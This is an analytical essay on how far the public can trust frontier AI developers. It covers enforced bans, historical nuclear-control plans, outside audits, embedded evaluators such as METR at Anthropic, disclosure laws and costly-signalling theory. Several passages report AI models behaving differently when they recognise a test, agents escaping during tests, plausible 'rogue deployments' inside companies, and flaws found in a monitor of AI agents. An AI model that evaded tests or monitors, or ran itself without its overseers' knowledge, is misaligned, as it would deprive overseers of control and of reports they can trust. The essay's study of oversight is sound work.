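| Private careful developers | Company leaders, staff and investors | Judge their own risk, stop when it is too high, and give up decisive power | Catastrophe, or rule by a company | Yes for a weak safeguard or false report; probably not for an escaped superintelligence or a takeover |
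| National project | One government and its security services | The same, without turning the AI on citizens or other countries | Catastrophe, dictatorship, or war with a frightened rival | Elections may correct it early on, but perhaps not once the rulers can manage without human helpers |
| International project | Member governments, the project's director, and those who enforce the ban on others | Build safely, share control, and stop everyone else | Catastrophe, or one member seizes the project | Members can withdraw early on; after success it is as hard as with a national project |
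| Enforced ban | Governments, inspectors and chipmakers | Find and stop forbidden work without abusing the power to search and shut down | Secret development, lasting oppression, or war over a disputed violation | Usually, if someone notices in time; not after a nuclear war or a secret superintelligence |
| Widely released models | The developers who release them and everyone who can run them | Refrain from mass harm, and fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them | An attack by any one of them | Defenders can sometimes repair the damage, but nobody can recall the weights |

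### Replacing an inspector and replacing a builder

Supporters of a ban can answer "you have to trust somebody" by pointing out that an inspector's failure can be corrected, since others can dismiss the inspector and tighten the rules. If the builder of a superintelligence fails, there may be nobody left to correct the mistake.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, failed seriously in Iraq but had time to learn and recover. During the 1980s it regularly inspected the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared, while Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium for a bomb. The agency learned the extent of this work only after the Gulf War of 1991. It then strengthened its methods, and in 1997 its board approved rules giving inspectors wider access.

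Iraq also shows that enforcers can act against a violation that doesn't exist. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded the country over weapons of mass destruction that it turned out not to have, although United Nations inspectors wanted more time. The war killed at least a hundred thousand people. An AI ban could lead to the same kind of mistake between nuclear powers. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, and such a strike might rest on faulty intelligence. A regime that can search every large computing facility on Earth would also be very useful to a would-be dictator. And if the regime suppressed every honest developer but missed one dishonest one, that developer would have no competitors.

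The dispute depends on how risky a ban is to enforce and how much safer building superintelligence becomes during it, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose that building superintelligence now carries a 9 per cent risk of irreversible disaster, and that enforcing a ban carries a 0.5 per cent risk each year. Over ten years, the risk from the ban adds up to about 4.9 per cent. If somebody builds superintelligence when the ban ends, the ban has reduced the total risk only if the risk of building has fallen below 4.3 per cent. After 19 years, the risk from the ban alone reaches 9 per cent. But if enforcement carries only a 0.05 per cent risk each year, a ten-year ban reduces the total risk even if the risk of building falls only to 8.5 per cent.

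The asymmetry therefore supports a temporary ban by an enforcer whom others can still remove, provided that people use the time to make building safer. It gives much less support to a permanent ban, and almost none to an enforcer with exclusive use of the most powerful AI, because nobody could replace such an enforcer either. That is a reason to keep enforcement and building separate. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 reached the opposite conclusion about atomic energy, recommending that one international authority do both.

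### The plan to share the atom

In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked a panel of consultants how the world might control such weapons. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led the panel, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer contributed many of its ideas.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report rejected a treaty that only outlawed bombs and sent inspectors to look for them. Fuel for power stations and fuel for bombs come from the same mines and pass through many of the same plants, so inspectors would have to follow every stage and guess at each country's intentions. The panel also doubted that people good enough to catch a clever cheat would accept a job that consisted only of policing. It proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants. Its staff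 would understand the technology because they worked with it. Any dangerous plant run by a country would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have plants of their own and time to respond.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added guaranteed punishment for violators, which none of the great powers could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries first ban and destroy atomic weapons and then discuss control. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no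 further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. By the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads.

Either order required one side to trust the other for several years. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and factories to foreigners while its rival kept the bomb. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its weapons and hoped for inspections later. Both sides had reason to be suspicious. Soviet spies had penetrated the wartime bomb project, Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and the Americans tested two bombs in the Pacific during the talks. Stalin might have refused any plan, so distrust may not have been the only reason the talks failed.

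The parallel with AI is closest on the order of concessions. Whoever is ahead will want to give up the lead last, and those behind will suspect that the plan exists to preserve it. Chips have roughly the role in Aguirre's scheme that uranium had in the panel's. The panel's case for letting the controllers build applies less well to AI, because engineers in 1946 knew how to run a reactor safely enough for an authority to take over the work, and nobody yet knows how to run a superintelligence that safely. This favours a ban alone, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, though they would still face the panel's problem of finding excellent people willing to spend decades policing it.

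### Distrust in 2026

People who distrust AI companies don't necessarily trust governments more. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024, 59 per cent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. In 2025 Pew asked more than 28,000 people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI. In the median country, 55 per cent trusted their own government to do it well, 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China, and both the United States and China would have to cooperate in an international project or a worldwide ban.

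These polls predate the incidents of 2026, and O'Neill gives reasons to be cautious about any such figures. People who say they distrust a supplier often keep buying from it. When they can't opt out, as with a public danger, their behaviour is poor evidence of whether they trust those responsible, and they lose nothing by complaining to a pollster. Still, the polls don't suggest that the public favours a particular institution to take over from the companies.

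Distrust had practical effects in September, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, endorsed a possible pause in AI development. Two days later, Olson reported for Axios that critics had quickly ended any hope of swift action. Some pointed out that Anthropic was warning that its product might destroy humanity while preparing to raise an expected $100 billion from investors. Others listed many financial and personal ties between Anthropic and METR, which Anthropic had suggested as a possible outside evaluator. Many safety organisations employ former OpenAI or Anthropic staff and accept free use of the companies' models for their research. Business leaders who favour open models feared restrictions on the Chinese ones that many American firms use. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and the investor Bill Gurley argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading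 companies could preserve their lead, which is similar to what the Soviet Union had suspected of Baruch.

Olson's account may overstate the role of distrust. Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, and companies that depend on cheap Chinese models would pay more, so both had reason to resist even a plan from people they trusted completely. But the complaint that a slowdown would freeze the leader's advantage has the same merit whoever makes it. The companies behind the plan could have weakened that complaint by offering terms that burdened the leader more than its followers, or by letting their critics choose the evaluators. By mid-September, several people with ties to Washington had told Axios that they were thinking of starting their own evaluation organisations.

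## How far outside checks can replace trust

An outside check makes a developer's character matter less. People who can inspect a company can ask whether outsiders would find out if something went wrong and could do anything about it, instead of having to judge whether its leaders are good.

An outside check prevents a disaster only if it detects the dangerous model and somebody then halts it. Most of the progress in 2026 was in detection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor spots 90 per cent of dangerous models in time, but only one finding in five leads anybody to halt the model. The audit then prevents 18 per cent of the disasters. A cruder inspection that spots half of the dangerous models, backed by a regulator who acts on four findings in five, prevents 40 per cent.

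### What an auditor would examine

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give a detailed plan for outside audits. Many of the 48 contributors, including three from METR, work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in more audits being done. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information can't replace auditing, because there are good reasons to keep some details secret and others take an expert to interpret.

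Their auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of a model, unintended harm by the model, theft of the model or its users' data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. For each, the auditors would check whether the company's statements are true, and then compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. A company that truthfully admits to a weak safeguard would pass the check on its statements but fail the comparison.

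The auditors would examine the whole company as well as its models. A model can do harm even if it is never sold, and testing its answers doesn't show who can copy its weights or overrule the safety team. Auditors would therefore need to interview staff and see the model's internals, the training process, the company's records of its decisions, and how it divides its computing power. Companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and potential buyers. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read it on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI summarise it, though the auditors would then have to trust the summary.

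The plan grades audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). AAL-1 was the best practice in the industry when the proposal appeared in January, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. At this level, auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. At AAL-2, the plan's near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the whole organisation. Nobody can yet carry out audits at AAL-3 or AAL-4, where auditors would take still less for granted. At AAL-4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company.

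An auditor who can't rule out deception has to rely on the developer to be roughly honest. The audits available in 2026 can therefore replace a good deal of trust in a developer's competence, but much less trust in its honesty.

Even an honest company can't show an auditor what it doesn't know about its own model. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model that recognises a test might behave well during it and differently afterwards. Under current voluntary arrangements, a main way for evaluators to detect this is to read the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. That catches only the suspicions a model writes down, and Apollo Research expects more capable models to hide them better.

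More basically, Cotra worries that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Nobody has agreed on what counts as a safe model, the way people have agreed on what counts as a debt when an accountant audits a balance sheet. Cotra would rather have evaluators investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other scientists would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but they could interpret the evidence themselves and tell which evaluators were good.

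Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues say that a change to a model or to the software around it can make a finding misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside the company can notice such changes as they happen. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept to its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

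Anthropic has since brought in several outside evaluators. According to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the consulting firm Accenture will test Anthropic's models and safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic admitted at the time that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks.

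Six METR researchers now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Under the terms reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

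These terms are good by industry standards. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture may have trouble meeting a strict version of that rule, since it shares a very large investment with Anthropic and makes money by helping businesses adopt AI. METR is a better test of the idea, and most of the argument has been about METR.

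The comparison with banks is the weakest part of Amodei's proposal. Karpf points out that the government requires banks to have supervisors inside them and enforces this with heavy fines. Anthropic, by contrast, can withdraw METR's access. Even legal power doesn't guarantee results. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 although its supervisors had already found serious weaknesses, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough. Evaluators who can only publish have even less power over a company, so they will need one that is willing to act on their findings.

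### The dispute over METR

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because of METR's social ties to AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges compares this with accountancy, where having lived with or dated someone at the client firm would generally count as a conflict of interest. SE Gyges also cites METR's size. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

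The most complicated complaint is about money. METR takes no cash from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models, which could be worth millions of dollars. SE Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme at the research institute RAND, which had received money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky used to work). Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic. SE Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the money would end up, but admits having no proof.

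METR says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies. These rules address the obvious ways of buying an evaluator, but not friendships between evaluators and company staff. METR also says that it uses a significant number of free tokens. It could probably weaken the complaint about this by paying for some of them, as METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in new commitments by August.

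Karpf's objection is about pay and careers. He says he keeps seeing entry-level jobs at Anthropic advertised at around $400,000, and asks who will match that for an evaluator at the next desk. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the employees they sit beside, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company eventually. The arrangement reminds him of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's accounts until Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron had paid Andersen about $52 million the year before, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work.

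METR gets no fees from Anthropic, so it isn't in Andersen's position. But its work depends on access, and fear of losing that access could influence it much as fear of losing a client influences an accountant. In its November assessment of Anthropic, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. The offer shows that the temptation Karpf described is real, although the evaluator resisted it in this case.

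METR's published record is the best evidence of its independence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that the risk from automated research was very low and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the company's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests. In its October review of misalignment risk, METR again criticized the evidence harshly but accepted the conclusion.

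These reviews can't show whether METR is a captured evaluator or an honest one. A captured evaluator could criticise Anthropic's methods while approving its conclusions, but so could an honest one if the conclusions were right and the arguments poor. The reviews do show that METR will embarrass Anthropic in public over details. Rejecting a conclusion that Anthropic badly wanted would be stronger evidence of METR's independence.

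SE Gyges goes too far in calling the comparison with bank regulators a "malicious lie", since Amodei openly named METR as an example and anyone could look up its ties. The complaint about authority is much stronger, because METR can't compel Anthropic to show it anything or to act on what it finds. METR has no such power over OpenAI either. People from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

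### What METR saw at Anthropic

The November assessment is a good case for judging how much an outside check can do, because METR was investigating how much AI was speeding up AI development, which matters to everyone and which nobody could measure from outside. The equivalent of about two and a half METR staff worked on it full time from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly half a year of one person's work, at a company with thousands of employees.

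They interviewed about fifteen of those employees and studied internal data on training compute, headcount and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that they received test scores for unreleased Anthropic models and the dates when most Anthropic staff gained access to models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but it was more open than METR expected. METR did not request or receive access to try the unreleased models itself. On Brundage and colleagues' scale, this review looks like an early attempt at AAL-2.

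METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Most of the team agreed with this estimate, but METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was a combined score from many benchmarks, which had been rising since October 2025 at about 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

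Being inside helped METR discount bad evidence as well as find good evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, whereas an outsider might have concluded that the company was developing AI 12 times faster. Brinsa explains that the figure doesn't measure the speed of AI development, because a researcher can set up an experiment in an afternoon and still have to wait for a training run.

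The access also exposed a gap between Anthropic's public and private statements. Its public risk report in August had said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and said that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording matched the central estimate, but did not show how close that estimate was to two or that the true figure could plausibly be higher. This is a modest fault, but hardly anyone outside the company could have found it without seeing the private report.

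Readers then had to take much of the assessment on trust. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. This included estimates of how quickly the company's algorithms were improving and details of its bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, and wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Cotra had hoped in September that readers of such investigations wouldn't have to do this.

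Anthropic's reason is serious, because instructions for speeding up AI research could worsen the race. But any good evidence that AI is accelerating its own development is likely to be useful to competitors, so the same reason will apply whenever the public most needs to see it. Anthropic also had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, a broader right than the one it announced for its embedded evaluators in October. A narrower rule might have allowed some of the material to be published. Giving a regulator an unredacted copy, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for some cases, could have let someone other than METR and Anthropic judge whether the conclusion followed.

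The plan also called for METR to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, something a bank could not do to its supervisor's inquiry. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but the split would have been one of the more revealing measures of its priorities, especially after OpenAI's failure to give its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised.

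### Checks that the law requires

Three states require some disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made reasonably and in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

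New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) gives the same revenue threshold, but developers will have only 72 hours to report a critical incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, though the audits do not begin until 2028.

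The fines are tiny for companies of this size. At a revenue of $81 billion a year, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every six and a half minutes. The laws probably work more through publicity, lawsuits and the reluctance of a company's lawyers to sign something false than through fines. They still improve on voluntary commitments, because a developer can't rewrite a statute overnight as it can its own policy.

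Annual audits may also be too slow. If models are improving twice as fast as before, a year between audits leaves as much progress unexamined as two years used to. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. None of the duties described above requires a developer to get an official's permission before training or releasing a model, so they help people find out what a developer is doing but do much less to help anyone stop it.

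### Models that only insiders have used

Tests before release don't cover the months when a company uses a new model internally. During that time the model may write code, run experiments and help build its successor, while the public still judges the company by its last product. Someone could also steal the model, and some of the agents in OpenAI's July incident escaped during tests.

In the first half of 2026, METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with some information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. The finding is cautious, but METR could have missed it by testing only the models on sale.

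California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of their risk assessments, normally every three months. This gives the state information that the public doesn't get. But the companies write the summaries, and an office that has never seen the models will find it hard to tell whether the assessments were careful.

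Employees can fill part of that gap if they are free to speak. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing staff who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update anyone who uses it on their response. These protections address some of the fear that OpenAI's and Anthropic's old exit agreements created.

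These protections are fairly narrow, however. They cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who finds a danger during other work may have to depend on more general laws. They also don't cover going to a newspaper. And an employee can report a problem only if somebody has noticed and understood it, and the leaders who dealt with OpenAI's July outage had not done so.

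### What the checks reveal about a good actor

Of the four conditions for a good actor, outside checks work best for ability, or at least for the part that consists of current safeguards and conduct.

| Check | Motive | Ability | Freedom to stop | Constancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Can catch misleading statements | Test current safeguards well, but not how a future model will behave | Can examine contracts and who has authority to halt work | Describe the company until its next big change |
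| Embedded evaluators | Can hear how leaders justify decisions in private | Can follow training and incidents as they happen | Can see whether the company accepts small delays | Can notice decline, if the company lets them stay |
| Disclosure laws | Reveal little, since a selfish company also has to comply | Bring faults to light, often after the event | Reveal little | Still apply when a company's leaders change |
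| Whistleblower protection | Can expose leaders who hide a danger | Depends on staff recognising the danger | Can expose a secret decision to carry on | Works under any leader, if staff dare to use it |

Freedom to stop is hard to audit because an auditor can examine only what has happened or what is in place now. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to halt despite heavy losses or to carry on. In an ordinary year, a thorough audit might pass 95 per cent of developers that would halt and 90 per cent of those that would carry on, because both have good reason to keep their safeguards in order. A pass would then raise the observer's estimate of the chance that this developer would halt from 50 to only 51 per cent.

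Auditors could learn more by borrowing another banking practice, the stress test, in which regulators assess whether a large bank would survive an imaginary recession. An auditor could work out how many months a developer could leave its machines idle before it ran out of money or broke a contract, and could check whether the people with authority to halt a training run know how to do it. This would test whether the developer was able to stop, but a company that passed with a year's cash in reserve could still decide to carry on if a rival were three weeks behind.

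## What evidence should change either position

In this section, a reliable developer is one that would stop when it should, even if that meant losing its lead. An observation is evidence of whether a developer is reliable only if reliable and unreliable developers would produce it at different rates.

Suppose an observer gives a developer a 50 per cent chance of being reliable. If 90 per cent of reliable developers and 80 per cent of unreliable ones would publish a safety framework, publishing one raises that chance only to 53 per cent. If 60 per cent of reliable developers but only 20 per cent of unreliable ones would delay a profitable model for months, a delay raises the chance from 50 to 75 per cent, because out of 100 developers of each kind, 80 would delay and 60 of those are reliable. In general, the observer multiplies the odds of reliability by the ratio of the two percentages,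 which is 9 to 8 for publishing and 3 to 1 for delaying.

Reliable developers are less likely to delay a model than to publish a framework, yet a delay is much stronger evidence of reliability. With these numbers, though, failing to publish a framework lowers the probability that a developer is reliable to 33 per cent, the same as failing to delay a model. An observer should therefore trust a developer barely more for taking a routine precaution, but a good deal less for skipping it.

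Ten independent acts, each as weak a signal as publishing a framework, would together raise the chance to about 76 per cent. But such acts are rarely independent, because an opportunist who does one for the publicity will do the rest for the same reason. Amodei lists nine costly decisions and, as Mowshowitz notes, points out that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each. If one motive explained all nine, the list would be little stronger evidence than a single item. But a wish to hold back Chinese competitors could explain support for export controls and can't explain filters that annoy biologists who are paying customers. A sceptic needs several explanations, so the list is still some evidence.

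### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the listener can't verify it and the speaker faces no direct penalty for lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the idea largely to Sobel and Crawford's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. The sender reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in. Under some further assumptions, messages become more informative as the two sides' preferences become more alike.

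An invented example shows how a small disagreement can make a developer's reports much less informative. Suppose the danger from a model is somewhere between 0 and 100, with every level equally likely. The public wants its response to match the danger, while the developer always wants a response 10 points milder. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the response it wants. The developer can then credibly report only whether the danger is "low" (0 to 70) or "high" (70 to 100). The public responds with the middle of the reported range, 35 or 85. A developer that knows the danger is 70 wants a response of 60, halfway between those two, so it switches from "low" to "high" at 70. The developer could use three categories if it wanted a response only 5 points milder, but its reports would carry no information if it wanted one 25 points milder.

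Like the public, the developer in this example wants a stronger response to a greater danger, and the two differ by only 10 points. A sincere company with investors could easily differ by that much, so outsiders should read a company's own rating of "low" as covering a wide range unless they can check the rating.

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that after Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, two colleagues who stayed confirmed part of what he had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10 per cent. He also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that more senior employees are more worried. These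 statements are more credible because the speakers would prefer them to be false, and employees of a company about to sell shares have little financial reason to make them. They are good evidence that staff can speak candidly, but they also give reason to doubt that the company can build dangerous AI safely.

Penalties for misleading statements can also make developers' claims more credible. California's law against misleading statements about catastrophic risk does this, and so do the rules for companies selling shares. Nolan points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have to disclose risks, perhaps including existential ones, in the prospectuses they give investors. A statement in a prospectus therefore deserves more weight than the same statement in an essay.

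### Costly signals

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when an action can reveal something that words can't. Employers can't see how productive an applicant will be, but they can see how much education the applicant has. In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. The more productive workers get the education, since 2 minus 0.75 is more than 1, and the others don't, since 2 minus 1.5 is less than 1. Employers can then tell the groups apart, even if nobody learns anything from the education.

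Education can signal ability to employers only because it is a greater burden for less able workers. If the burden were the same for everyone, everyone would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing. Similarly, a sacrifice, however large, reveals a developer's character only if an indifferent developer would find it less worthwhile than a sincere one would.

A pause costs a sincere developer and an indifferent one the same revenue, but the sincere one also values the extra safety. As an invented example, suppose a pause costs $10 billion and improves a developer's reputation by an amount worth $4 billion. If the sincere developer values the extra safety at $8 billion and the indifferent one values it at nothing, only the sincere one pauses. If the improved reputation is worth $11 billion, both pause, and observers can't tell them apart. If the pause costs $20 billion, neither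 does. Observers therefore learn most from signals of safety when a developer gets little reward for looking safe. Anthropic delayed its training run in November while it was preparing to sell shares, when a reputation for care may have been worth more than usual, though investors may equally have disliked the delay.

A 2023 brief by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals differently, as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it backs down. It applies four kinds to AI:

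- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
- **Sunk costs** are paid at the start, for example on facilities for testing models.
- **Installment costs** come due later, as with continuing verification of how a developer uses its chips.
- **Reducible costs** are paid at the start but can be recovered over time, as with research that makes models easier to interpret.

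Tying hands has a poor record among frontier developers because they have lost little by backing down. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February, and Nolan reports that by September it was seeking a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Reducible costs are weak evidence if the research also improves the product. Installment costs look more promising, because a developer that lets evaluators in has to decide every month whether to keep doing so, and observers can see if it stops.

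Individuals send costly signals too. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. Someone who only wanted attention could have waited for the shares, so this is strong evidence that he meant what he said, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. But he also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, so his sacrifice is evidence that he sincerely feared the pressure to race would make it cut corners later.

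In the discussion of Carlsmith's move to Anthropic, an employee with shares said they had thought fairly seriously about irrevocably committing all of them to donations, or never taking possession of them. They were drawn to this mainly because the company would then have someone visibly free of financial bias "when things got crazy". Never taking the shares would show this more clearly, because someone who plans to donate shares still wants them to be worth a lot.

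### Why good conduct in easy times says little

When safety requires little sacrifice, reliable and unreliable developers behave alike, so neither years of good conduct nor a clean audit is much evidence of whether a developer would give up its lead for safety. Even delaying a release by a few weeks is weak evidence, because an unreliable developer would do the same if it valued the gain in reputation more than the lost time.

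*Dynamic signaling with stochastic stakes* (Gryglewicz and Kolb, 2022) analyses this problem mathematically. An agent is either strong or weak, and in each period it decides whether to keep up good conduct that requires some sacrifice. Strong agents always do, but weak agents do so only while their reputation benefits them enough, and that benefit varies with outside conditions. One of the paper's examples is an oil company that is tempted to cut its green projects when oil prices are historically low.

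If the agent started the period with a probability *p* of being strong, and a weak agent would give up with probability *R*, then an agent that carries on has a probability of being strong of

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *R*))

If *p* is 50 per cent, carrying on leaves it there if no weak agent would give up, but raises it to 67 per cent if half of them would and to 91 per cent if nine in ten would. Gryglewicz and Kolb show that reputation improves only when conditions become harder than ever before. Once an agent has survived a bad year, surviving another equally bad one adds nothing. By this reasoning, a second six-week delay in 2027 would add almost no evidence unless it was harder on Anthropic than the first.

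Smaller sacrifices do predict larger ones to some extent, because they rule out the least reliable developers. Suppose the largest loss a developer would accept for safety is below $1 billion for a quarter of developers, between $1 billion and $10 billion for a quarter, between $10 billion and $100 billion for a quarter, and above $100 billion for the rest. A developer picked at random has a 25 per cent chance of being in the top group. That chance rises to 33 per cent if it accepts a loss of $1 billion, and to 50 per cent if it accepts $10 billion. Further $10 billion sacrifices, however many, would not raise it again. For a company worth $2 trillion, a 5 per cent fall in value is a loss of $100 billion, and losing the race could cost much more.

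Even this may be too generous, because a developer can plan ahead. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) shows why people build a reputation through reliable conduct, and also that they can sometimes gain by exploiting it. An unreliable developer that understood this would make every small sacrifice so that people would rely on it when it had the most to gain from betraying them. A developer close to building decisive AI has an unusually strong temptation to betray that trust, because the gain is enormous and the developer may never need anyone's good opinion again.

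Small sacrifices can still make a company more likely to make large ones, because they attract employees who care about safety and give managers practice in halting a training run. OpenAI's staff forced the board to reverse its dismissal of Altman, and a different staff might force a company to keep a promise. I give this effect some weight, but nobody has measured it.

Anthropic's history shows that small sacrifices are a limited guide to what a developer will do later. Carlsmith thinks the company took costly steps in its early years to avoid pushing the frontier, which suggests that its reluctance was "genuine – albeit, defeasible". It later pushed the frontier anyway. Carlsmith is also wary of any argument for Anthropic that relies on the company doing the right thing even when that would cripple its business.

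### What the parties say would change their minds

People who disagree about developers could make progress by saying in advance what would change their minds. Amodei comes close when he writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". But he doesn't say what evidence would change his belief, and the burden of proof oddly falls on those who doubt that AI can be built safely. Hubinger can say that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, and the company still wouldn't have to stop, because lacking a plan doesn't prove that safe building is impossible. A stricter promise would be to stop at a stated level of capability unless outsiders agreed that the company had a working method.

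Carlsmith says he would leave Anthropic if he concluded that working there was a mistake, and that he would have strong reason to leave if the job kept him from writing publicly as he wants to. If he does leave, he expects it will most likely be for a better opportunity elsewhere. He doesn't list the conditions that should make Anthropic itself drop out of the race, and a reader of his post asked him for them.

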